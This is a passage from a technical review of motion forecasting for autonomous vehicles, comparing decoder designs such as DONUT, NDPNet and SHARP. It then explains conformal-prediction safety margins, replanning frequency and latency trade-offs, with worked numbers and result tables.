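| With both | 1.176 m | 0.722 m |

The basic version had a third fewer parameters than QCNet and a lower final error, so size does not explain the improvement. Refinement alone slightly increased the final error, and Knoche and colleagues saw some instability in training, which disappeared when they added overprediction. Differences of one or two centimetres could also come from the random starting point of training.

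The complete model's average error was no better than QCNet's, although its final error was 6% lower. This suggests that it was more accurate than QCNet in the last seconds and slightly less accurate in the first. The researchers' plot of error against horizon also shows an advantage at longer horizons. The researchers attribute the basic version's higher average error to its coarser input, since it compresses each second of motion into one unit, while QCNet keeps every tenth of a second.

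The supplement to *DONUT* (2025) reports a larger gain for agents that turn by at least 45 degrees, whose final error fell 15%, from 2.39 to 2.04 metres. It also classifies 100 scenes in which even the best of six forecasts missed by more than 5 metres. The forecast was too slow in 27 scenes and too fast in 19, and it missed a turn in another 19. A further 27 involved rare events, such as a vehicle leaving the road or making an illegal manoeuvre. A better decoder can help with missed turns, but speed errors often depend on what the driver decides later.

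QCNet already decodes in chunks, so the comparison shows the value of a unified network with up-to-date inputs, but not whether chunks are better than a single pass.

### NDPNet: separate paths for near and far

Hu and colleagues base NDPNet on the idea that the near part of a forecast depends largely on past motion, while the distant part depends on the road layout and other context. NDPNet has a specialised pathway for each part and a transition module to connect them, whereas most decoders handle both parts in the same way. A training penalty based on the physics of motion also discourages inconsistent changes of heading.

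Errors can easily enter where the two pathways meet. If the near forecast ends at 12 metres per second and the distant one begins at 10, the car appears to brake at 20 metres per second squared over a tenth of a second, which is impossible. The transition module and the training penalty both address such mismatches.

On Waymo's data, NDPNet ranked first for best-of-six average and final error at three, five and eight seconds. It did this without averaging several models or filtering out near-duplicate trajectories. Its lead at three seconds shows that its advantage is not limited to the distant part of the trajectory. But the ranking compares complete models, so it cannot separate the effect of the split from that of the encoder or the training penalty.

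### SHARP: using the last forecast to improve the next

SHARP, the model by Prutsch and colleagues, decodes each forecast in one pass, but it processes recorded motion in successive one-second windows, carrying its summary of the scene from one window to the next. It also gathers information about the lanes and agents around the six endpoints of its previous forecast. This gives the decoder detail about the distant road without the model having to generate the forecast in steps.

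An error in the old forecast affects the new one only indirectly, because the endpoints select which part of the map to use. In a test, randomly shifting the endpoints by up to 5 metres in each direction raised the final error only from 1.19 to 1.23 metres. In a chunked decoder, a 5-metre error would carry into the starting position of the next chunk.

The next table shows SHARP's best-of-six final error on six-second Argoverse 2 forecasts as its components are added one at a time. It gives separate results for agents with a long history and agents that have only just come into view.

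| Version | 5 s of history | 1 s of history |
|---|---|---|
| Standard streaming | 1.28 m | 2.57 m |
| With information around old endpoints | 1.22 m | 2.49 m |
| With matching of each agent to its own past | 1.19 m | 2.55 m |
| With dual training | 1.20 m | 1.48 m |

*Dual training* makes each forecast twice, with and without the stored summary, and scores both. It raised the error by one centimetre for agents with a long history and cut it by 42% for new arrivals, such as a car that has just emerged from behind a parked van.

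Since the first forecast needs only one second of history, an 11-second recording leaves ten seconds to predict, compared with the usual six.

| Horizon | 6 s | 7 s | 8 s | 9 s | 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History available | 5 s | 4 s | 3 s | 2 s | 1 s |
| Best-of-six final error | 1.20 m | 1.48 m | 1.76 m | 2.06 m | 2.48 m |

The error doubles between six and ten seconds, partly because the history gets shorter. With one second of history and a six-second horizon, the error was 1.16 metres for forecasts that began one second into the recordings and 1.48 metres for those that began at five seconds, evidently because the later parts of these recordings are harder to predict. The eight-second error is almost the same as NDPNet's on Waymo's data, but the two datasets are too different to compare the results.

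### Gains before and after three seconds

All three designs supply the distant part of the forecast with information that the agent's past motion doesn't contain. DONUT moves its reference point along the predicted path, NDPNet has a separate pathway for distant context, and SHARP uses its previous endpoints. The table shows where such changes reduced the best-of-six final error.

| Change | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s | 6 s |
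|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet: chunks and refinement instead of one pass | – | 3% | – | – | 14% |
| Wang and colleagues: chunks and refinement instead of one pass | about 0% | – | 6% | – | 12.5% |
| SHARP: matching each agent to its own past | – | 27% | 17% | 5% | 2% |

In the first two rows, changing the decoder helps little before three seconds and increasingly afterwards. The test by Wang and colleagues is stronger evidence because it uses the same dataset throughout. DONUT's results also fit this pattern.

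SHARP shows the opposite trend in the table. It changes the model's memory by matching an agent to its own past, which helped most in short forecasts. Those forecasts also had the longest histories, which may explain some of the trend. Still, the table supports Hu and colleagues' view that recent motion matters most at first and the road ahead matters more later. A team that wants better three-second forecasts should probably work on the encoder and its memory before changing the decoder.

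### Computing time and the choice

Longer chains of decoding steps take longer to run. On an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, QCNet took 23.7 milliseconds per forecast, the basic version of DONUT 65.7 and the complete version 129. Knoche and colleagues had not tried to optimise DONUT's speed. DONUT's figures are for six-second forecasts. At the same time per step, the complete version would take about 170 milliseconds to forecast eight seconds. A predictor that updates ten times a second has 100 milliseconds per forecast. *TURBO* (2025), a study of driving systems that send some of their work to the cloud, allows 250 milliseconds for motion prediction, based on the reported running times of open-source driving software. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 3.75 metres in that time.

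SHARP took 33 milliseconds for 16 agents and 57 milliseconds for 64 agents on the older RTX 3090. Prutsch and colleagues left out refinement during decoding because they judged that it added substantial delay for marginal gains. The QCNet and FutureNet-LOF tests suggest that refinement helps a one-pass decoder more than that, although SHARP may already get much of the same benefit from its old endpoints. Reusing earlier computations also saves time, and in a scene with 190 agents it cut QCNet's encoder time from 82 milliseconds to 13.

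For horizons up to three seconds, a one-pass decoder is a good default, with a motion model if the planner needs drivable paths. For six to eight seconds, the useful addition that requires the least computation is a second pass that uses the map around the predicted endpoints. Predicting in chunks of one or two seconds is worth the extra time mainly where turns are common, such as at city junctions.

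How the software picks six trajectories from the model's output can matter as much as the decoder. In Knoche and colleagues' 2026 paper, a single model had an average final error of 1.03 metres on Waymo's test set when endpoints were chosen for small distance errors, and 1.33 metres when they were chosen to cover more possible futures. Soft mAP was 0.16 with the first method and 0.50 with the second. The endpoints at three, five and eight seconds were chosen separately and do not form continuous paths, so a planner could not use them directly.

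Engineers can check stored forecasts for signs of failure without knowing what the vehicles went on to do. They can count heading changes that no car could make, measure how far apart the modes' endpoints are, and plot the share of predicted points that fall outside the road at each second. A rise in that share after three or four seconds suggests that the decoder lacks information about the road ahead. Kinks at regular intervals suggest that the chunks of the trajectory are badly joined.

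## Turning forecast error into safety margins

Even a good decoder's predictions are off by several metres at eight seconds. A planner therefore has to keep the ego vehicle some distance, called the *safety margin*, from each agent's predicted position.

### Fixed and widening buffers

The simplest margin is a fixed buffer, such as 1.5 metres around every agent at every moment of the plan. In the drone recordings used for *Hi-FLoop*, the average error for whole scenes was 6.4 metres at eight seconds, and extending the fitted error curve back to one second gives about 7 centimetres. A 1.5-metre buffer is therefore about 20 times the average error at one second, but only about a quarter of it at eight seconds.

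Two cars 1.8 metres wide, each centred in a 3-metre lane, pass with 1.2 metres between them. A planner with a fixed buffer wider than that could not make this pass, even when the oncoming car is one second away and its position is almost certain. When planning eight seconds ahead, the same planner would accept a gap that an average forecast error could close.

A small fixed buffer is still useful for errors that don't grow with the horizon, such as a wrong estimate of a vehicle's width. The rest of the margin should widen with time:

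margin(t) = b + r(t)

The planner can calculate r(t) from the predictor's spread. For a Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ in every direction, the 95% region is a circle with a radius of 2.45σ. Standard deviations of 0.1, 0.5, 1.2 and 3 metres at one, three, five and eight seconds give radii of 0.24, 1.2, 2.9 and 7.3 metres. This margin can also adapt to the situation, because a predictor can output a wider spread for a cyclist looking over one shoulder than for a car on a straight road.

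σ is itself a prediction and can be wrong. If the predictor's σ is half what it should be, the "95%" circle contains the agent only 53% of the time. Forecast errors also tend to fall into a low-error group and a high-error group, which a single Gaussian describes badly. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (Yang, Lee and Han, 2025) instead measures the radius ε that contains the chosen share of past errors, then sets σ = ε / 2.45 (for 95% in two dimensions) so that the Gaussian matches the data at that level.

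### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction calculates the radius from past errors on held-out data, without assuming that they follow any particular distribution. The *split* version keeps the data for this step separate from the training data. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, combined it with a receding-horizon planner. The procedure is:

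1. Train the predictor, freeze it, and set aside K recorded trajectories that it has never seen. These are the *calibration* trajectories.
2. Run the predictor on each of them and compute a *score*, for instance the distance between the predicted and true positions three seconds ahead.
3. Choose an acceptable probability of a miss, δ. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take number p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. That score is the radius. If p is larger than K, there are too few trajectories and the radius is infinite.
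4. Enlarge each forecast agent by the radius.
5. Find a path that stays outside the enlarged agents, drive its first step, and repeat with a new forecast.

With 19 trajectories and a δ of 5%, p is 19, so the radius is the largest of the 19 errors. If the next trajectory comes from the same source, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the largest error. The next trajectory's error therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the radius.

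### One bound per step or one per trajectory

That guarantee covers a single moment, but a plan has to be safe at every step of the forecast, and eight seconds in half-second steps makes 16. Lindemann and colleagues calculate a radius for each step and combine them with a *union bound*, which uses the fact that the probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the probabilities of a miss at each step. For 95% coverage over the whole forecast, each step may then miss in only 0.05 / 16 = 0.31% of cases, which requires at least 319 trajectories. With exactly 319, the radius at each step is the largest error in the data, so one faulty recording can determine it.

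The alternative is one score for the whole trajectory, its largest normalised error:

score = largest value, over all steps h, of (error at step h) / s(h)

Here s(h) is a typical error at that step, calculated from other data. Dividing each error by s(h) keeps the eight-second error from dominating the maximum. The margin at step h is q × s(h), where q is the radius from step 3 of the procedure and now has no unit. The whole trajectory stays inside its margins with probability 95%, and 19 trajectories are enough for calibration.

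| What the 95% guarantee covers | Union bound | Single score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 steps, one agent | 319 | 19 |
| 60 steps, one agent | 1,199 | 19 |
| 16 steps, 20 agents | 6,399 | 19 |

In the last row, the single score is the maximum over agents as well as steps, and each calibration example is a whole scene.

The union bound also makes the prediction regions larger than necessary, because a forecast that is wrong at four seconds is usually wrong at four and a half. In one test by Lindemann and colleagues with simulated pedestrians, 498 of 500 trajectories (99.6%) stayed inside their regions at all 20 steps, against a target of 95%.

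With a single score, a poor choice of s(h) makes some regions larger than necessary, though the guarantee still holds. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) sets s(h) to the largest error at each step in the training data. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) optimises the weights on a calibration set reserved for that purpose.

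### From 19 trajectories to four radii

Suppose a team has 19 calibration trajectories and checks the forecast at one, three, five and eight seconds. It uses training data to set s to 0.2, 0.8, 2.0 and 5.0 metres for those times. All the numbers are illustrative. The table shows a typical trajectory and the three with the highest scores.

| Trajectory | 1 s | 3 s | 5 s | 8 s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
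| Steady driving | 0.1 m | 0.4 m | 0.9 m | 2 m | 0.5 |
| Braking for a pedestrian | 0.2 m | 1.4 m | 3.6 m | 8 m | 1.8 |
| Wrong initial speed | 0.42 m | 1.2 m | 2.2 m | 4 m | 2.1 |
| Unexpected turn | 0.2 m | 1.0 m | 4.0 m | 12 m | 2.4 |

The unexpected turn scores 12 / 5.0 = 2.4. For 90% coverage, p is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 2.1. For 95%, p is 19 and the score is 2.4. Multiplying by s gives the radii:

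| Coverage | 1 s | 3 s | 5 s | 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.42 m | 1.68 m | 4.2 m | 10.5 m |
| 95% | 0.48 m | 1.92 m | 4.8 m | 12 m |

The 10.5-metre radius at eight seconds comes from an error of 42 centimetres at one second, because all four radii share the same multiplier. The union bound would give no finite radius here, because even for these four moments alone it would need 39 trajectories for 90% and 79 for 95%.

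These circles are too large for ordinary traffic. At the junction, if the oncoming car goes straight on, the two cars pass each other after 4.75 seconds, with 1.7 metres between them in lanes 3.5 metres wide. The 90% radius for a forecast that far ahead is about 4 metres, so the planner finds no permitted path in its own lane and starts to brake. Once the cars are three seconds from passing, the radius is down to 1.68 metres and the path is allowed again. The planner would brake like this for every oncoming car.

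Treating lengthwise and sideways errors separately solves much of this problem, because on a straight road most of the error lies along the road. If the sideways s at five seconds is 0.5 metres and the multiplier rises to 2.4 because the score now includes more errors, the sideways margin is 1.2 metres and the ego vehicle can pass. Kim and colleagues treat each coordinate of a vehicle's position and heading separately in this way.

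When a predictor outputs several modes, the score can be the distance from the agent's actual position to the nearest mode. Using the outcome to pick the mode is valid here, unlike in the best-of-six error on a leaderboard, provided that the planner avoids the enlarged agent in every mode. With six modes, the ego vehicle has to stay clear of all six futures, including very improbable ones. A contingency plan with a separate branch for each future can ease this restriction.

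The ego vehicle doesn't follow its own plan exactly either. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) calibrates the largest gap between a robot's planned and actual paths, then shrinks the free space by that amount. A planner can add this margin to the one for forecast error. If each holds in 95% of cases, both hold in at least 90%.

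### What the guarantee leaves out

The coverage guarantee is an average over cases. If 90% of drivers go straight and their predicted regions contain their actual paths in 98% of cases, while 10% turn and theirs do so in only 68%, the overall coverage is 95%. The drivers who turn are the ones most likely to enter the ego vehicle's path. A team can calibrate each manoeuvre separately, but the planner doesn't know which manoeuvre a driver will choose, so the team has to group cases by something the planner can observe, such as the lane or the indicator.

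The probability is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the coverage for a particular set may be lower. With 19 trajectories and a target of 95%, the true coverage is below 88.6% for one calibration set in ten. With 1,000 trajectories, that figure rises to about 94%. Nineteen is the minimum for a finite radius but far too few for a reliable one. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, account for this variation by choosing δ so that the coverage holds with 99% probability over the choice of calibration data.

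Coverage of 95% is low for driving. If a car passes 500 agents in a day and each has one forecast with 95% coverage, about 25 of them leave their predicted regions. Most of these misses are harmless because the agent moves away from the ego vehicle or the next forecast corrects the error in time. Raising the coverage requires much more calibration data. With the union bound, covering an hour of driving at two steps a second would take 143,999 calibration trajectories. A conformal margin therefore cannot replace safeguards that do not depend on the forecast, such as minimum-distance rules.

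The guarantee also assumes that calibration and deployment data are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. Snow, a new city or a software update to the tracker can break this assumption. Forecasts from the same drive also tend to have correlated errors, so a thousand forecasts from ten drives provide far less information than a thousand independent ones.

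### How the ego vehicle changes the data

Even in the same city and weather, the ego vehicle's own driving can make old calibration data misleading. If a new margin makes it brake earlier, pedestrians who would otherwise have waited will step out, and the old recordings contain few such cases. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the car doesn't influence other road users and argue that this roughly holds when it drives conservatively.

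Binny and Dixit tested what happens without this assumption. They simulated two or three vehicles crossing a circle while predicting and avoiding each other. They collected 1,000 calibration trajectories from vehicles driving without margins, then switched the margins on. In the two-vehicle tests, only the ego vehicle used margins, and the target was at most 15% misses. In the three-vehicle tests, all the vehicles used margins, and the target was at most 10%.

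| Vehicles and margin | Misses | Collisions | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, no margin | – | 43.0% | 57.0% | 6.1 s |
| Two, calibrated once | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% | 7.6 s |
| Two, recalibrated | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 6.7 s |
| Two, recalibrated and retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% | 6.8 s |
| Three, no margin | – | 35.2% | 24.5% | 8.7 s |
| Three, calibrated once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% | 11.0 s |
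| Three, recalibrated | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% | 13.3 s |
| Three, recalibrated and retrained | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% | 11.9 s |

A run succeeds if the ego vehicle reaches its goal within 30 seconds without a collision, and the times include only successful runs. With two vehicles, a single calibration produced margins that were far too wide, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three, the same method produced margins that were much too narrow, with four times as many misses as intended. The ego vehicle's influence can therefore make margins too wide or too narrow. Coverage also does not directly measure safety, since a 40% miss rate led to collisions in only 2.3% of runs. The two-vehicle test had 200 runs, so collision rates of 0.5% and 1.5% are one and three collisions.

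The remedy in the table is to repeat the calibration. In each round, the vehicles drive with the current margin, and the researchers measure the errors and blend the resulting radius with the old one. They repeat this until the radius stops changing. In the best version, they also retrain the predictor each round. The radii settle if each change in the margin causes a smaller change in the next round, but this condition may not hold. In the three-vehicle test without retraining, the radii stopped changing after four rounds, then began to change again when the researchers continued. Until the radii settle, the method guarantees nothing about the next round, a limitation that *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also points out.

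Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, provide a guarantee for every round by adding an allowance for the change in the plan:

next radius = measured radius + β × (largest change in the control inputs)

The constant β limits how strongly other agents can react to the ego vehicle. In one simulation, a car drove near a pedestrian who moved away from it, and the predictor deliberately ignored this reaction. With a single calibration, the share of pedestrians who stayed inside the predicted region fell to almost zero, against a target of 90%. Recalibrating without an allowance for the reaction also failed in the early rounds but recovered once the radius had settled. With the allowance, coverage stayed at the target while the radius shrank to about 0.78 metres, compared with 0.54 metres for the single calibration.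 The smaller radius from the single calibration let the planner score better on its objective, but the coverage guarantee was no longer valid.

In a second test, with drones, the radius fell from a deliberately cautious 8 metres to 3.8 after one round and about 1 metre after five. All the methods avoided collisions, which the researchers attribute to the other drones having been trained to avoid them. The method's weak point is β, because nobody knows exactly how strongly human drivers react. A team can estimate β from data, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate the estimate is. Each round also needs many runs with the same plan, 1,000 in the pedestrian test, so the method is better suited to preparing a new software release than to making decisions on the road.

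When the shift is small and its size is known, another option is to widen the regions enough to cover every distribution within that distance of the calibration data, as *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) suggests.

### Updating the margin while driving

An adaptive margin changes during the drive according to how often recent forecasts have missed. In a common form,

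next radius = radius + η × (miss − δ)

where miss is 1 if the agent left its region and 0 otherwise, and η sets how fast the radius changes. With a δ of 10% and an η of 0.5 metres, each miss widens the radius by 45 centimetres and each hit narrows it by 5. The radius is in balance when there is one miss for every nine hits. If heavy rain makes forecasts worse and the right radius rises from 4.2 to 6 metres, the margin needs at least four misses to catch up.

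This method does not assume that the data stay the same, but its guarantee is weaker because it covers only the average miss rate over a long drive. The misses could therefore all occur at junctions. The car also has to wait eight seconds to find out whether an eight-second forecast was right.

The guarantee also requires that keeping the margin wide for long enough brings the miss rate below the target. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) calls a driving policy with this property *eventually safe*. The requirement could fail in dense traffic, where a wide gap encourages other drivers to cut in and their manoeuvres are hard to predict.

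In *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a long-range planner sets its margins from a fixed calibration set, while a local planner adjusts its margins with live observations. This division makes sense for a car because feedback on a one-second forecast arrives soon enough to be useful.

### Calibrating the whole pipeline

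A margin around each agent doesn't directly say how close the ego vehicle will come to anyone. Because a planner can exploit forecast errors, the errors on its chosen path may also be worse than average. Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, address both problems by calibrating the planner's final output. For each chosen path, they calculate the expected *clearance*, the smallest gap between the ego vehicle and any agent over the next four seconds, and compare it with the clearance from the recorded future:

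score = expected clearance − realised clearance

The method calibrates on whole driving sessions. Each session's score is the worst among its planning moments, so moments within a session may depend on each other in any way, and only the sessions have to be exchangeable. The usual rule turns the session scores into a correction q, and the method certifies a path if its expected clearance minus q is at least zero. This calibrates errors in prediction, path choice and geometry together, but any change to the planner requires a new calibration.

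The study used 300 nuPlan sessions from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, half for calibration and half for testing. It estimated the expected clearance either from a single predicted future or by averaging over the worst 10% of sampled futures.

| Estimate | Target | Correction q | Coverage | Paths certified | Falsely certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single future | 90% | 1.43 m | 93.3% | 68.7% | 0.7% |
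| Worst 10% | 90% | 0.03 m | 96.7% | 87.3% | 2.0% |
| Single future | 95% | 3.66 m | 96.7% | 40.7% | 0.7% |
| Worst 10% | 95% | 0.24 m | 97.3% | 84.0% | 1.3% |

The calibration kept coverage above the target with either estimate. With the better estimate, the planner could certify 84% of paths at the stricter target instead of 41%, which made the guarantee much more useful. False certificates occurred in one to three of 150 sessions, too few to rank the methods.

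The guarantee limits how often a path is both certified and unsafe, but not the share of certified paths that are unsafe. At a 90% target, the limit is 10% of all paths, so if the planner certified only one path in five, half of the certified paths could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee.

When Chang and Ahmed calibrated each city separately, with 50 sessions each, the single-future correction at the 90% target was 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh, 0.66 in Boston and 2.70 in Singapore. They attribute the Singapore figure to a few large errors and warn against using the numbers to rank the cities. Still, a correction calibrated in one city may not suit another, or even the next 50 sessions in the same city. With the worst-10% estimate, the three corrections ranged from 0.02 to 0.24 metres.

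The test doesn't show how large the correction becomes when a session's score is the worst of hundreds of planning moments, because each session contributed only one. It also doesn't show how the method performs when other agents react to the planner's chosen path, because the recorded agents couldn't. In a separate closed-loop test on 50 scenes, a simplified version without calibration replaced the planner's choice when the expected clearance was negative. Collision results did not change, the average driving score fell from 0.944 to 0.940, and the average minimum clearance rose by less than 2 centimetres.

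### The price of caution

Wider margins can delay arrival. Yang and colleagues prove that enlarging the radii never makes the earliest possible arrival sooner. They tested this with a simulated robot among 40 moving obstacles, in 500 runs per setting. With enough computing time, an accurate predictor with small radii brought the robot to its goal without a collision in 97.4% of runs, in 170 steps on average. A predictor that needed less computation but had larger radii succeeded in 95.8% of runs and took 195 steps, 15% longer. Some of its failures occurred because the planner found no permitted path.

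When computing time was limited, the result reversed. The accurate predictor could process only some of the obstacles and succeeded in 71.0% of runs, compared with 93.8% for the faster predictor. Using the accurate predictor only for the most dangerous obstacles gave a 93.0% success rate, with 13% fewer steps than the faster predictor alone. Step counts include only successful runs, which can make a method that fails in the hard cases look more efficient. The obstacles also never reacted to the robot.

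A margin can also improve progress. Kim and colleagues tested parking manoeuvres with a car and with a tractor and trailer, where the uncertainty concerned the vehicle's own motion among stationary obstacles. Adding a conformal margin to a planner that already checked its paths raised the success rate from 72.9% to 82.3% for the tractor and trailer, and from 78.1% to 84.4% for the car. The full system had no unsafe run in 288 trials. Collision figures alone would have left out the 15.6% of car trials and 17.7% of trailer trials in which it stopped or failed to park.

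### When no permitted path is left

Safety margins can grow until they fill the road and leave the car no path, which Lindemann and colleagues call the robot freezing problem. In their test in the CARLA simulator, a car crossed a junction with four pedestrians. Planning the whole 30-second drive at once was impossible because the prediction regions for later times left no room. Replanning twice a second with a five-second horizon worked. One of 100 test runs broke the distance rule, fewer than the five the guarantee allowed.

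To achieve this, the researchers weakened the method in several ways. They used the smallest radius measured for each look-ahead time, and they calculated the radii for 30 steps instead of the drive's full 60. With their 1,500 calibration trajectories, covering all 60 steps would have made every radius the largest error in the data. They also added *slack variables*, which let the planner break a margin at a cost:

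distance to agent ≥ margin − slack, with a penalty proportional to the slack

A planner that is allowed slack in its safety margins always finds a path, but the safety guarantee doesn't hold in any planning cycle that uses the slack. The slack is worth recording, because frequent use means the margins are wider than the car can keep.

Liang and colleagues lower the confidence level until a path exists. In the example with the oncoming car, a 90% region blocks the lane but a 50% region might not. The risk the planner accepts is still bounded, because the probability of a miss along the path is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step. The method shouldn't lower the confidence for the next second of driving, when there is no time to correct a mistake.

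Distant margins are safer to relax than near ones, because the closed-loop guarantee of Lindemann and colleagues uses only the regions one step ahead, provided the planner finds a permitted path in every cycle. The distant regions help meet that condition by keeping the car out of dead ends, so shrinking them increases the chance of getting stuck later. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) meets the condition by gradually relaxing the constraints as new observations update the regions. Its method plans to the end of a fixed mission, so it would suit a single junction crossing better than an open-ended drive.

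Kim and colleagues keep a checked stopping manoeuvre ready, and their planner uses it if every longer path fails the check. Stopping works well in a car park, but on a road it can cause a rear-end collision. A car that stops halfway across a junction is also in more danger than one that continues, so the planner should check that the car will be able to leave a junction before it enters.

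## Re-predicting and replanning: how often, and when it makes drift worse

Safety margins are widest at the far end of a plan, but the car seldom drives that part because it makes a new forecast and plan several times a second. Each new cycle removes only some errors. If a learned model drives the ego vehicle, more frequent cycles can increase collisions.

### What a new cycle corrects and what it leaves

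Each replanning cycle starts with fresh measurements of the other road users. Suppose a car ahead brakes at 1 metre per second squared while the predictor assumes it will keep its speed. The forecast is wrong by 12 centimetres after half a second and by 18 metres after six seconds. A planner that replans every half second drives through only the first half second of each forecast, so its immediate movements never depend on the 18-metre error. A new cycle also replaces plans that no longer work, such as a lane change into a gap that has since closed.

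A biased model repeats its error in every cycle. If the car ahead brakes at 3 metres per second squared and the predictor still assumes constant speed, each three-second forecast places the car up to 13.5 metres too far along the road. The planner reacts to the speed the car has already lost, but not to the braking still to come. The ego vehicle therefore brakes late and then hard, however often it replans. Extra cycles also don't reveal what an oncoming driver intends to do at a junction before the driver acts.

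An error in the ego vehicle's own position can also carry over from one plan to the next. Suppose the car is 10 centimetres to the right of its planned path. If the next plan starts from the point where the old plan placed the car, the controller keeps steering back towards the old path. If the plan starts from the measured position, the offset becomes part of the new plan, and the car returns only if the planner corrects for it. A planner with a map and a penalty for leaving the middle of the lane does this, but a model that learned from recordings of good driving may not.

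### The distance covered during the delay

A plan takes effect some time after the measurements it is based on, and the table shows how far the ego vehicle travels in that time.

| Delay | 30 mph | 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.3 m | 3.1 m |
| 0.2 s | 2.7 m | 6.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 6.7 m | 16 m |
| 1 s | 13 m | 31 m |

A planner can use the commands it has already sent to work out where the ego vehicle will be when the computation ends, and start the plan from there. For other road users, it has to rely on a forecast.

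If a pedestrian steps out just after a measurement, the car detects them only at the next one, so its longest reaction time is the replanning period plus the delay. With a period of 0.1 seconds and a delay of 0.2, that is 0.3 seconds, in which the car travels 4 metres at 30 mph and 9 metres at 70 mph.

Weng and Yun (2026) added delays to a network that drives a car in the CARLA simulator using one camera. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, every version of the network completed at least 11 of its 12 runs. Collisions jumped at 150 milliseconds, and at 200 milliseconds no version completed more than one run.

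This sharp limit applies to a network that outputs a single steering and throttle command, which the car holds until the next one arrives. In these runs the time between commands also grew with the delay, so the test does not separate their effects. Systems that output a whole trajectory can tolerate more delay, because a controller can keep following it until the next one arrives. The simulator used for RoaD, a training method described below, includes a control delay of 200 milliseconds, and even without RoaD training the model collided in only about 5% of runs.

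Sensitivity to delay also differs between trajectory planners. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) tested planners in a simulator that keeps running while they compute. VAD's driving score was 24.6% below its published value, while TCP's barely changed. Driving performance depended on both the average delay and how much it varied from frame to frame.

Laboratory timings tend to understate the delay on a vehicle. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes tests of a large driving model on a real car with a deadline of 1.2 seconds. The model met the deadline when the researchers counted only its own computation, but missed it when they included input and output. The software also began each computation with a new camera frame, which it took every half second, so 99.5% of plans came 1.5 seconds after the last. A car at 30 mph covers 20 metres in that time.

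### A slower, better model or a faster, worse one

A more accurate prediction model usually takes longer to run, and the delay can cancel its advantage. Tran and colleagues measured this by giving a planner called DESPOT different amounts of computing time. DESPOT searches through many possible futures and calls the predictor repeatedly, so it can explore fewer futures when the predictor is slow. The table shows a driving score from 0 to 1 that combines safety, comfort and speed.

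| Predictor | Time per forecast | Real time | 10 times as long | 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM, a small neural network | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT, a larger neural network | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Nearest recorded trajectories | 224 ms | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

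When the planner ran in real time, it drove best with constant-velocity predictions. The small network did better only when the planner had 30 times as long, and the larger network never did. The differences in the last column are small for tests of 50 scenarios each. A slow predictor would also hurt driving much less if the planner called it only once per cycle.

Extra computing time improves some models. *SlackDrive* (2026) adapts the amount of computation to the time available, and its planning score rose from 83.3 with a limit of 180 milliseconds to 85.9 with 250 and 87.8 with 340. In the 160 milliseconds between the shortest and longest limits, a car travels 2 metres at 30 mph and 5 metres at 70 mph. Whether the better plan is worth the delay depends on the car's speed and how suddenly the situation can change.

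Some systems therefore change the model's workload as they drive. The planner in *An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning in Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving* (2026) can refine its plan in ten steps when its 100-millisecond cycle allows, or in three when an earlier module has overrun. Weng and Yun switched between image sizes, using larger images only near traffic lights, where small details matter. With delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds, they counted 15 red-light violations, compared with 42 when the network always used the smaller images. The switching version completed every run without a collision. The network relied on the simulator to detect when a light was near, but a map could provide that information on a road.

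Another approach is to run a slow model and a fast one side by side. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SWIFT*, put a video model with two billion parameters on one graphics processor, where it summarises how the scene is likely to develop. A planner about a seventh of that size runs on a second processor, combining the latest summary with current camera images. Three conditions keep the two in step:

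- The slow model must look at least as far ahead as its update interval plus its computing time. In the closed-loop tests it looked 2 seconds ahead and needed 1 + 0.94 = 1.94.
- It must finish each update before the next one is due. It took 0.94 seconds of the 1 second available.
- The fast planner must finish within its own cycle. It took 110 milliseconds of a 100-millisecond cycle, so it missed this condition slightly.

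The summary was always between 1 and 1.9 seconds old. When the researchers removed the current camera images, the driving score fell by 10.8 points from 80.3, and success in emergency braking fell from 88% to 62%. Fresh input matters for sudden events, although the planner was not retrained to drive without the images. The benchmark's standard rules pause the simulated traffic during each decision, so the score of 80.3 leaves out the effect of the 110 milliseconds.

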